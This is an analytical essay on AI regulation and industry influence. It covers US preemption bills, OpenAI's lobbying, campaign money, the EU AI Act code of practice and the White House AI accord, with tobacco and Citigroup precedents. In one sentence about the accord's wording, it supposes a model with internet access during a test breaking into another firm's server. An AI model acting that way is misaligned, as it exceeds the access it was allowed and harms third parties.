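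Their June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists some of the laws affected, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The sponsors said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned where development ends and deployment begins. The line is hard to draw. For example, a state rule that a chatbot must refuse to discuss methods of suicide with a child concerns deployment, but a company may have to retrain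 the model to comply.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, replaced that line with a list. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases.

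| Text | What states would lose | What developers would owe in return | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most laws aimed at AI | Nothing new | Ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No power directly; some broadband money | Nothing new | Until a president revokes it |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessments, whistleblower protection | Three years |
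| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, obedience to emergency orders | No expiry date |

The July bill covers much less than the June draft, but its preemption clause never expires, whereas the June clause would have expired after three years. A state that disliked the July terms would need Congress to change the law.

Under the clause, a state licence for dangerous models would also be illegal. The section on auditing covers any requirement that a developer get "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, like the one in California's SB 1047, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so a state might still be able to impose one.

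The part on incidents also has a gap. Read literally, it stops states from requiring any AI developer to report safety incidents, but the federal duty to report applies only to frontier developers. A company that trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, might not have to report incidents to anyone. A court could close the gap by reading the limit on states as covering only frontier developers, since the heading mentions only "frontier AI".

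### What the bill offers in return

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the federal duties in three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at release and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending exceeds $10 billion, it must hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

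A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which addresses the complaint that companies write their own rules. The official could also raise the thresholds, which would exempt some developers from the law, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower them.

The bill would give the commerce secretary statutory power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. If the government had justified its June order against Fable 5 on those grounds, the order would have been unenforceable under the bill. The bill therefore moves decisions within the federal government as well as away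 from the states.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) assessed the FRONTIER Act in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no further action. In September, some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced.

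They would start from a different text. On November 19, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Under floor preemption, the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does, and stronger state laws would remain in force.

### OpenAI's plan for matching state laws

While preemption was stuck in Congress, OpenAI pursued "reverse federalism", its plan to build a national standard from matching state laws. In a May 2026 Politico interview, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Chris Lehane said he had modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, largely because they did not let people sue.

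Lehane explained the company's change of venue by saying that California and New York were going to regulate in any case, and that the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. Preemption would prevent state legislators from passing a strict law, while matching laws leave them that option but also give them a finished alternative that other states have already adopted.

In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that such a law should include a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these requirements. He also wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better. A legislator who followed this advice would not consider state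 testing before release, and probably would not consider a state licence.

According to Lehane, governors were the most useful officials for this plan. He told Politico that Gavin Newsom and New York's Kathy Hochul worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has fought OpenAI over these laws, said the company had weakened New York's law mostly by pressing Hochul to copy California's. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one interest group had engineered his decisions. Lehane has a reason to exaggerate his success and Newsom's office has a reason to deny it, so neither statement is strong evidence. But Lehane and Calvin, though opponents, agree that OpenAI worked through the governors.

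OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that required outside audits, which California and New York did not require. Calvin had expected the company to oppose the audits and said he was pleasantly surprised. A template can therefore get stricter as it moves from state to state, at least when the company promoting it agrees.

In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a campaign group that wants federal law to override state law. She sees no contradiction, because in either venue the question is "who holds the pen". Her account fits the evidence fairly well, but Brockman's donations are his own, and OpenAI has also asked California to toughen a law it once fought.

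### Campaign money on both sides

Brockman helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but they must disclose their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised "more than $125m" by early 2026 from donors including Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The group follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had raised $193 million for the 2026 elections.

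In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that favours regulation. Public First Action is a "social welfare" nonprofit, which can campaign without naming its donors, so the group that favours regulation has the weaker legal duty to disclose its funding. The public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it.

According to Politico, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May 2026. Federal totals omit this money because the Federal Election Commission collects reports only on federal races. Yet California's legislature has passed more AI law than Congress.

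Leading the Future spent well over $1 million against the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In the November elections, industry groups did poorly overall and groups that favour safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Transformer also judged that AI as an issue had decided few votes outside some local contests. A group's record of wins is a poor measure of its power because the group can back candidates who would have won anyway.

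### A threat that costs nothing

Campaign money can affect a bill even if nobody spends it. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), by the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, argues that a politician may give way to a group that can credibly threaten to help her opponent, and the group then has no reason to pay. Public records of contributions therefore show only part of the group's influence.

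Suppose a state senator values a bill to license AI models at 10 points and her seat at 200. She thinks a hostile campaign would reduce her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, a loss worth 20 points to her. If she sees a 20% chance that the group would target her, her expected loss is 4 points, and she introduces the bill. She then sees the group spend a million dollars against a legislator in another state who sponsored a similar bill. She raises her estimate to 60%, which raises her expected loss to 12 points, and she drops the bill. In this way, one campaign in New York could deter sponsors in a dozen states, while the records would show spending only in New York.

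But the threat may weaken if the group's candidates lose. She may decide that its money would cut her chances by only 4 points. Her expected loss would then fall to 4.8, and she would introduce the bill after all. On these numbers, November's results should have made legislators more willing to introduce such bills.

There is little evidence that the threat of campaign spending has deterred legislators from pursuing AI bills. The attack on the RAISE Act's sponsor shows that the threat is real, but it came after his law had passed. New York did weaken that law before it took its final form, but Lehane attributed the governor's caution to the state's economy, not to campaign money. Illinois passed a stricter law while the industry's groups were spending heavily. Some legislators may still have abandoned bills because of the threat, but showing this convincingly would require at least one documented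 example, with the draft, the date it was dropped and the legislator's stated reason.

Advocates also use pressure. In early June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also helped found Public First Action, which Anthropic funds. Trahan still released her draft that week with the preemption clause in it. The campaign may have contributed to her later move to a floor, but the change of control in the House explains it at least as well.

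### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a single national rule usually begin with the cost of differing state laws. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York. But most bills never become law, and only three states had passed frontier safety laws by July 2026. Those laws resemble each other. Lehane argues that a patchwork of laws diverts money from safety at start-ups and small companies. The frontier laws place their main duties on large developers, so his argument is stronger against broad AI laws, such as Colorado's original act, than against frontier laws.

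Thierer's better argument is that California or New York may end up making policy for Texans, who cannot vote there, because a company that sells one model nationwide will often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. Defenders of state regulation have no complete answer to this. The argument that states lack expertise is also sound for testing, which needs staff, computing power and sometimes secret information that no state has. But it doesn't show that states are unfit to require a published report or to fine a company for lying in one.

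One argument for state experiments is speed. In a statement on the June draft, quoted by Roll Call, Carson said that state lawmakers had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Another is that states can learn from each other. Illinois added audits to what California and New York had done, and the FRONTIER Act also includes audits. States learn less from experiments about catastrophes, which are too rare to compare results between states, but they can find out whether auditors exist, what they charge and whether companies cooperate.

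How Congress words a preemption clause may matter as much as whether it passes one. The White House's March 2026 framework targeted state laws that impose an "undue burden". The phrase comes from constitutional law and, according to Just Security, gives courts little guidance. Tech Policy Press' *Do We Need a NIST for the States* argues that vague terms favour AI companies, because a state attorney general with few lawyers may drop a case rather than litigate the definition.

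Trahan's floor would answer many of the objections to preemption, but it gives up much of the uniformity that developers want. It also requires someone to decide which law protects people more. If federal law required a report on every serious incident within 15 days, and a state required one within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone, a developer and an attorney general could disagree about which rule was stronger.

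## Writing the details after the main decision

Much of a law's effect depends on details such as whether a deadline is 15 days or 24 hours. Legislators often agree on a duty in general terms and leave an agency, a standards committee or a group of invited experts to supply the definitions, test methods and deadlines later. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 turned that phrase into deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

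The choice of test can matter even more than a deadline. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a screening tool assesses 1,000 people. It correctly assesses 95% of the 900 who grew up speaking the employer's language but only 60% of the 100 who did not, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. The tool would meet a standard of 90% accuracy overall but not one of 90% for each group. The European Parliament left the choice between such standards to others.

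A company that failed to get a bill amended may have more success when officials write the details. Few journalists follow this work, which can take years of meetings, and the people doing it need facts that only developers have. The company no longer has to defeat a proposal, because it can accept the duty and argue about how to measure compliance. Its knowledge also makes it a legitimate adviser, since officials who write a testing rule without consulting anyone who runs such tests may well demand something impossible.

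### OpenAI and the high-risk label

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators had to decide whether those duties should fall on the model's developer or on the business that used it to hire people.

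OpenAI wanted the obligations for high-risk AI to fall on the business using its model. In June 2022, three of its staff met European Commission officials in Brussels and, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, raised concerns that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made the white paper public after TIME obtained documents through freedom of information requests.

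In the paper, OpenAI recommended dropping a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that a person could mistake for authentic human work. It wanted to rely on the Act's labelling rules instead. It also asked for exceptions for minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check. Finally, it made the reasonable request that developers be able to update a model for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment.

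Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 without the amendment that OpenAI disliked. It had added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions and placed a shorter set of duties on "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

She was right about the result, but Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties belonged with whoever chose a high-risk use. Member governments had put a similar exemption, for AI output that was "purely accessory" to a decision, into their joint position in December 2022. OpenAI said it wrote the paper because policymakers had asked for its views. The documents are therefore much better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of whose argument persuaded Parliament.

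They also show OpenAI taking different positions in different places. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. That month he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. A company can consistently want licences for a few future systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. But an American legislator who heard only the testimony would have known little about what OpenAI was asking for in Brussels.

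### The late push for self-regulation

In November 2023, with negotiations on the EU AI Act almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. According to Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish information about each model and would face no penalties at first.

France and Germany each had an AI developer to protect. Mistral, in Paris, had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser, and he also held shares in the company. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had warned against regulating the models themselves. Both companies had access to their governments and a motive to influence them, so it is reasonable to suspect that they did. But a government that wants a national AI industry can worry about the cost of rules without being lobbied, and Italy joined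 France and Germany without having a developer of similar standing.

The deal of December 2023 included binding rules despite the three governments' objections. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

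The deal kept codes of practice, but as a way for developers to show that they meet these duties. A developer that refuses to follow a code has to prove compliance some other way. This is much stricter than the self-regulation France, Germany and Italy had proposed, because the duties are binding and the Commission can reject an inadequate code and write common rules itself. Still, the Act left most of what "test the model" and "reduce its risks" mean in practice to a code that no legislature would vote on.

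### Ten months of drafting

The Commission's AI Office began work on the code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. Independent experts drafted the text, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They published drafts in November, December and March and the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of May 2.

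Most participants attended large online meetings and sent written comments. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, called this privileged access in an April 2025 report and argued that it had weakened the code.

The Commission was open about the workshops, explaining that developers would have to carry out the code. The Act supports treating developers differently from other groups. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The unequal access therefore began with a choice that legislators made in public. The best place to check whether it changed the code's text is the list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk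 model must assess.

The November 2024 draft of the code listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that developers could consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code changed what they had agreed. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process that month because the draft did not deal adequately with threats to reliable information.

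In the final code, developers must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider wider categories, including public health and fundamental rights, and decide whether their model poses a systemic risk in any of them. Considering discrimination is therefore no longer purely optional. Unlike with biological weapons, though, a developer can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

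Industry groups had pressed for a shorter list, so the change fits the campaigners' account. It also fits the Act's legal definition of systemic risk, which is limited to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, because much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants. But the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers of these models, so the drafters had reasonable legal grounds for either list. Showing that the workshops decided the outcome would require notes from those meetings or an account from a drafter who changed their mind in one.

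The final list resembles the one in companies' own safety frameworks, but the Commission can enforce the code. The code also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it advertises for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The requirement's effect will depend largely on how many developers use these exceptions.

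Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, nearly the opposite of the campaigners' complaint. Both could be partly right, since a code can add paperwork on one subject and leave another out. Meta was still bound by the law, but its refusal counts against the idea that the developers as a group got a code they were happy with.

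### Technical standards

For high-risk systems, the Commission asked two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards on matters such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but few will want to, because they would then have to persuade a regulator that it is good enough.

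National standards bodies send experts to draft the text, then vote on the finished version. In a January 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the joint AI committee. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9% came from civil society. Drafting takes years of unpaid work, which a large company can fund but a small charity usually can't.

But a headcount is weak evidence about the content of a standard. Companies disagree, and a seller of hiring software, for example, wants different tests from a seller of audits. National bodies cast the votes, and the Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the law. A stronger study would follow one clause, such as one on how to measure accuracy for minority groups, and record who proposed each version. Outsiders would find that difficult because the committee's working drafts are not public.

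The committee also missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. The delay gave anyone who disliked the high-risk rules a strong argument for postponing them.

### The Digital Omnibus

In early July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. On November 19 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules after all, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

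Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than a set date. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional deal that kept the delay but replaced the flexible start with fixed dates. Both sides then had to approve the deal formally.

| Duty | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Provisional deal |
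|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| Registering a system that its provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Dropped | Required |
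| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

The switch to fixed dates changes the incentives of companies on the standards committee. Under the Commission's version, delays in the committee would have postponed the law, so a company on it that wanted more time could have gained it by raising another objection. With a fixed date, the same company has a reason to help finish the standard, because without one it would have to prove compliance from scratch.

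The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to have governments encourage such training instead. The negotiators added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A bill to loosen a law can therefore end up adding restrictions if the legislature can amend it.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl matched many of the Omnibus's provisions to requests in technology companies' lobbying papers. The Commission's explanation was that standards, guidance and national regulators were not ready, and that companies would face needless costs if the rules took effect without them.

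The Commission's explanation accounts well for the delay, since the standards were late and several countries had yet to appoint a regulator. The reversal between July and November still needs explaining, because the standards were already late in July. Possible causes include pressure from companies and from the US government, whose vice president, JD Vance, had attacked Europe's approach to AI regulation in a speech in Paris that February.

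Missing standards cannot explain why the Commission wanted to drop registration, because a provider needs no technical standard to register a system. Under the Act, a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and the public register lets outsiders see that it has done so. The Commission justified the change as a way to reduce paperwork, which companies had asked for, and here the campaigners' account fits the text better than it does on the delay. But the Commission was already committed to cutting paperwork across all its laws and might have done the same without being asked.

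Frontier developers gained less from these changes than the term "Big Tech" suggests. The main delay helps businesses that sell or use AI for hiring, credit and similar purposes, some of which are large technology companies. The duties on general-purpose models did not change, although the July letter had asked for a pause in those too. A companion proposal on data protection would help developers more directly, by making it easier to justify training models on personal data.

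### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took about a week, whereas the code of practice took ten months and went through three public drafts. President Trump announced the accord on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to some future system.

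*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The document sets no penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom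 said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

These sources are all anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations separately reported the same account, which makes it fairly strong. The earlier drafts are not public, so nobody outside the group can tell what the officials changed, or whether anyone suggested a stricter commitment and then dropped it.

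Trump's own views are a simpler explanation than Meta's influence for why binding rules were not on his agenda. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that hours before the announcement he had promised that the government would never "stifle" AI, and that he rejected calls for guardrails. Because Trump did not want a law, the alternative to a voluntary pledge was probably no pledge. Zuckerberg's draft is more likely to have affected what the companies promised than whether the promise was voluntary.

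Some signatories also treated the matter as still open. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start", and its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If members of Congress take Sacks's view, the accord could weaken the case for legislation, but there is no good evidence yet that any of them has dropped a bill because of it.

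The details came later here too. The White House task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 it met the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on the deadlines that Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

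The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. An auditor can help write good standards, but it would later be checking its own work. The accord also lets each company choose its auditor. It sets a deadline for hiring the auditor, which a company could meet just by signing a contract, but no deadline for finishing the audit.

The commitment on board review is worded more softly. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Somebody has to decide what "unexpected" means, as with "without undue delay" in Europe. Suppose a company gives a model open internet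 access during a test, and the model breaks into another firm's server. One company's standard might count any entry without permission as unexpected, while another's might count only entry that the test's designers did not foresee.

In Europe, the Commission can reject a developer's interpretation of its duties and fine the developer. Under the accord, each company decides what its commitments mean in its own internal standards, which it does not have to publish. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended the lunch, did not sign the accord.

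## Earlier industries that wrote the terms of their own regulation

Outsiders rarely see a frontier developer's records of what it wanted from a law and how it tried to get it. Lawsuits and leaks have made such records public for a few older cases in tobacco, banking and data privacy. Researchers can therefore test a method for detecting corporate influence on these cases first, checking whether it detects the influence shown in the records. A fair test also needs cases in which the industry lost or its advice helped. *Law Proofing the Future* recounts the economist George Stigler's view that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A set made up only of industry victories would seem to confirm that view even if it were wrong.

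### Tobacco and the rules for making rules

In the mid-1990s, British American Tobacco expected European governments to restrict tobacco advertising and smoking in public places. Its managers decided to change how the European Union made all its laws, not just those on tobacco. They wanted the EU to be legally required to assess a risk, and to compare the costs and benefits of acting on it, before proposing any measure.

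*Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the campaign from internal papers that tobacco companies had to release after US lawsuits. The researchers reviewed almost 6,800 documents, found 714 relevant, and interviewed 16 people, half of them current or former European Commission staff.

BAT presented its proposal as good government, and weighing costs against benefits is hard to object to. But consultants had told BAT that benefits are often harder to assess than costs. If a smoking ban would cost businesses €200 million and prevent 300 deaths over 30 years, for example, the businesses could document their costs, while officials would have to estimate the deaths and then put a price on a life. The ban's benefits would exceed its costs if officials valued a life at €2 million, for a total of €600 million, but not if they valued it at €500,000, for a total of €150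 million. BAT and its allies hoped to weaken the precautionary principle, which lets officials act against a serious danger before scientists agree about it.

A consultancy, Charles Barker, advised British American Tobacco (BAT) to lobby through a "front" organisation and to enlist other big companies. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a respected Brussels think tank, which set up a Risk Assessment Forum for BAT and its allies. Chemical, drug and oil companies joined, as did Mars and Tesco. The campaign concentrated on governments that were renegotiating the EU treaty in 1996 and 1997, and the British delegation proposed a protocol that became part of the Treaty of Amsterdam. Under the protocol, the Commission was to "consult widely" before proposing laws and to keep burdens on businesses and others proportionate to the goal. BAT described this in a paper as an "important victory".

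The same paper claimed that the EU now had a framework that "demands cost benefit analysis and risk assessment", but the passage it reproduces from the protocol mentions neither. BAT and the think tank were unsure how officials would read the protocol, so they kept lobbying after the treaty was agreed. Staff also have a reason to claim credit when they report to their superiors. The European employers' federation already favoured cost-benefit analysis in 1995 and might have pressed for it without BAT. Smith and colleagues conclude that BAT and other large companies fundamentally altered EU policymaking. Their documents are very strong evidence of what BAT planned and how it pursued the plan, but weaker evidence of how much difference the plan made.

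By 2010 tobacco companies had used the new procedures to delay EU tobacco laws, but apparently not to stop or seriously weaken them. Chemical companies did better against REACH, an EU law that makes them supply safety data on their products. They paid consultants for impact assessments that greatly exaggerated the law's costs. One firm, Arthur D. Little, was already working for the German chemical industry when the Commission hired it. It used the same methods for both clients, and its estimate of the industry's costs was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative one. The industry succeeded in weakening a requirement to replace some of the most hazardous chemicals.

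Peeters, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*, note that when the EU revised its tobacco products law, tobacco companies expected its newer "Smart Regulation" agenda to increase their influence. The agenda did not prevent a strict law. Cigarette packs must carry health warnings with pictures on 65% of the front and back, although the companies' side did win a reduction from the 75% the Commission had proposed.

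Interviews alone would not have revealed BAT's campaign, because none of the Commission staff who spoke to Smith and colleagues showed any awareness of it. David Byrne, the EU's health commissioner from 1999 to 2004, said it "would be shocking" to learn that the European Policy Centre had advocated for the tobacco industry. Comparing texts would not have revealed much either, because the protocol was short and general, and a government tabled it.

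### Citigroup and the derivatives bill

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose "push-out" rule required banks with government-insured deposits to move some of their swaps into separate companies without that insurance. A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate.

Lipton and Protess's *Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills* (May 2013) used emails to show that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to loosen the rule reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Legislators had copied two crucial paragraphs nearly word for word, changing two words to make them plural. Citigroup replied the same day in *Strengthening Financial Reform* that it had taken "a lead role" in working with other banks and members of Congress.

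Citigroup argued that the rule would push swaps into less regulated firms and make the financial system riskier. Others had said so before Citigroup drafted anything. According to *Swaps Bailout Prevention Act* (2012), the House Committee on Financial Services' report on an earlier bill, Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures deposits, both raised serious concerns while Congress was writing the Dodd-Frank Act. Barney Frank, after whom the act is partly named, told the committee in 2012 that the rule gave no extra protection.

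The earlier bill would originally have repealed the rule. After some members objected, Citigroup's lobbyists circulated a compromise in late 2011, and the 2013 bill included most of it.

| Text | Swaps that an insured bank had to move out |
|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Certain swaps on commodities, shares and credit |
| Repeal bill, May 2011 | None |
| Amended bill, February 2012 | Only swaps based on bundles of loans, with exceptions; some foreign business exempt from the rule altogether |
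| House bill, October 2013 | As in February 2012, without the foreign exemption |
| Law, December 2014 | As in October 2013 |

The compromise was adopted instead of the original rule or full repeal. The part of the rule that remained cost Citigroup very little. Howard (2015), one of the bank's senior lawyers, told two members of Congress that the market for swaps on bundled loans had been very small since the crisis and that Citigroup did no material amount of business in it. He also wrote that these were the only swaps that had collapsed in the crisis. A legislator who wanted to prevent a repeat of 2008 might have chosen this text, as might a bank that wanted a rule with little effect on its business.

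The 70 lines attributed to Citigroup are a poor measure of what it obtained. Much of the 2013 U.S. House bill, the *Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act*, replaces "insured" with "covered" so that American branches of foreign banks get the same treatment as domestic banks. The main exemption takes up about two lines and lets a bank keep all swaps "other than a structured finance swap", the bill's term for swaps based on bundled loans. If Citigroup had supplied only those two lines, a line count would have made its role look trivial.

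Publicity changed some votes. Representative Daniel Kildee backed the bill in committee, where it passed 53 to 6, but opposed it on the House floor once he knew who had drafted it. He complained in NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013) that members should not have to learn such things from a newspaper. Nick Allard, a veteran lobbyist, answered in the same report that members are responsible for what they propose, whoever wrote it. Allard's answer fairly assigns blame for a bad law, but Kildee could not know to check a clause more closely for a bank's interests until he knew that a bank had written it.

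The House passed the bill in October 2013 by 292 votes to 122. Only 70 Democrats supported it, fewer than expected, and Mother Jones' *Citigroup Wrote the Wall Street Giveaway The House Just Approved* (2014) attributes this partly to the press coverage. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group that opposed the bill, thought the result made Senate action much less likely. The White House also opposed the bill in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2013), and the Senate never voted on it.

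The exemption became law anyway fourteen months later, when congressional leaders put it in a spending bill that had to pass to keep the government open. President Obama signed the package on December 16, 2014. The exemption in the U.S. Code (2018) has the same wording as the House bill, although people sometimes describe the 2014 version as revised. Mother Jones reported that legislators "snuck" it in at the last minute. Howard replied with a list of dates showing that the House had already attached the same text to another spending bill that June and passed that bill in July. Most of the other financial provisions in the earlier spending bills were dropped in the final negotiations, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *Senate Approves Appropriations Bill Amending Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014).

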